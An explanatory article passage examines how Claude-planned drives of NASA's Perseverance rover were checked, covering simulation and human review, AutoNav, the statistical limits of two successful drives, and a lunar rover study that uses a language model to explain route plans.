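Whether the simulation could have found the problem depends on its terrain data. If the data came only from orbit, the ripples would have been as unclear in the simulation as in Claude's pictures, and a route across their edges could have passed because the plan and the simulation shared a mistake about the terrain. With terrain built from the ground-level pictures, the simulation could have shown the wheels crossing a ripple. It would also have needed an estimate of how soft the sand was to predict whether the wheels would sink.

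Neither JPL nor Anthropic describes the terrain data in the simulation. Anthropic attributes the change to the ground-level pictures and doesn't mention a warning from the simulation.

| Check | Information about the ground | Could it reveal the ripples? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's review of its own route | Orbital images and slope data | Only as well as they show from orbit |
| Simulation | Not published | Only if the simulated ground included them |
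| Human review | Ground-level pictures as well | Yes |
| The rover's hazard avoidance | Pictures taken during the drive | Perhaps, if their shape stood out |

Adding checks helps less when they all use the same information. Suppose that 5% of hazards don't show in the orbital data, and that each check of that data independently finds 90% of the others. Two such checks will miss 6% of all hazards, and a third lowers this to 5.1%. If the third check instead uses ground-level pictures and finds 90% of what the first two missed, 0.6% of hazards go undetected.

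The simplest improvement would be to give Claude the ground-level pictures too, though they can't show ground hidden behind a ridge. Another possibility is to judge the ground during the drive. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that interprets both images and text to score every pixel of a rover's camera image against a description of drivable terrain. A planner then uses the scores to decide where the rover can go and how fast. The researchers tested this on a real rover on Earth and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers. The method relies on ground that looks like loose sand behaving like loose sand.

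### What the rover could correct by itself

Perseverance's own navigation software, AutoNav, steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints. Brown (2026) explains in *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* that AutoNav builds a three-dimensional view of the ground from pairs of camera images. It estimates the rover's position, identifies rocks, steep patches and other hazards, and chooses a safe curve around them while the rover keeps moving. Because AutoNav works on Mars, its feedback doesn't have to travel the 362 million kilometers to Earth.

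AutoNav was active during the second drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover continually comparing several possible paths on a height map made from data it collected on the way. The rover therefore used feedback to carry out Claude's open-loop plan, and its safe arrival was partly due to AutoNav.

AutoNav has only the view from the rover's position and can't plan very far ahead, so it might steer around a rock toward a worse hazard that is still out of view. To limit this risk, the plan includes "keep-in zones" that AutoNav's routes must stay inside. The zones are based on the planners' wider knowledge of the terrain, so their reliability depends on how accurate and complete that knowledge is.

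According to NASA's description of the second drive's map, the rover's actual path closely matches the one through Claude's waypoints, which suggests that AutoNav made no large detours. A small swerve around a rock might not be visible at that scale, and JPL has not published how often AutoNav corrected the path on either drive.

AutoNav also protects against some planning errors better than others. If Claude had overlooked a boulder, the rover would probably have driven around it and lost a little time. Soft sand is harder to detect from a height map because it can be as level as firm ground, and a rover that gets stuck in it may never get free. Missing a patch of sand is therefore a more serious planning error than missing a boulder, and the engineers changed the route because of sand.

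### What two drives can show

The drives showed that Claude could write usable commands in a specialized language and that its routes worked after some human editing, but they provide very little evidence about how often such plans would fail.

Even if half of all drives failed, two in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. From these two successes alone, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 78%. Engineers have good reasons to think the real rate is much lower, but those reasons come from their other checks and from experience with the rover. Showing from successes alone, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1% of drives fail would take 299 in a row.

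Even 299 successes would measure the reliability of the whole process, including the reviewers and AutoNav. To assess Claude separately, JPL would have to record how many of Claude's waypoints the reviewers changed and what would probably have happened without those changes. Anthropic reports that "only minor changes were needed", but neither it nor JPL has published a count.

JPL could collect such evidence without risking the rover by having Claude plan drives that Perseverance has already made, giving it only the information available before each drive. Engineers could then compare Claude's routes with what the rover found. Perseverance had driven more than 45 kilometers by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), so there is plenty of material for this test.

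The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. The effect on safety depends on where they save that time. They found the ripples by studying ground-level pictures, so spending less time on that step would weaken the check that mattered most here.

JPL does not appear to have reported any further AI-planned drives in 2026. In August, Brown still described the December drives as two demonstrations, and JPL's October release attributed the choice of waypoints to rover planners on Earth. Perseverance has another AI system, the On Board Planner, which Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. It makes scheduling decisions on the rover and is separate from the route planning with Claude.

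There also seems to be no technical paper on the drives. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang et al., 2026) cites JPL's press release when it mentions them, although one of the researchers works at NASA.

### A planner with a model to explain it

Ho and colleagues gave the language model a more cautious role in their own system, which plans simulated trips for a rover near the Moon's south pole. A search algorithm chooses the route. The language model can rerun the algorithm under conditions a scientist requests and explain the results, but it can't override them.

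In one example, the rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, for 5.5 hours each, and reach a goal. The sun is so low that glare disturbs the rover's cameras in some directions, so its speed depends on its heading and the time. The order of the sites therefore affects how long the trip takes. The algorithm's plan took 20.15 hours before any extra surveying, while a different order that a user imposed took 24.45 hours and missed the deadline.

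The system also runs a plan many times with random variations in speed. In 200 such runs, the original plan met the deadline 99.5% of the time. Repeated runs test a plan well against delays that engineers know how to describe. But they would not have revealed the sand ripples on Mars if the map lacked them, because every run would have used the same map.

When GPT-5.4 was the assistant, Claude Opus 4.8 judged that 90.9% of its answers agreed with the planner's output. That figure fell to 26.7% when the assistant had no access to the planner and its documents. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered and GPT-5.4 judged, the full system scored only 65.3%, so the result depends heavily on which model answers and which one judges. A wrong explanation could persuade a scientist to approve a bad route, though it can't change the route directly.
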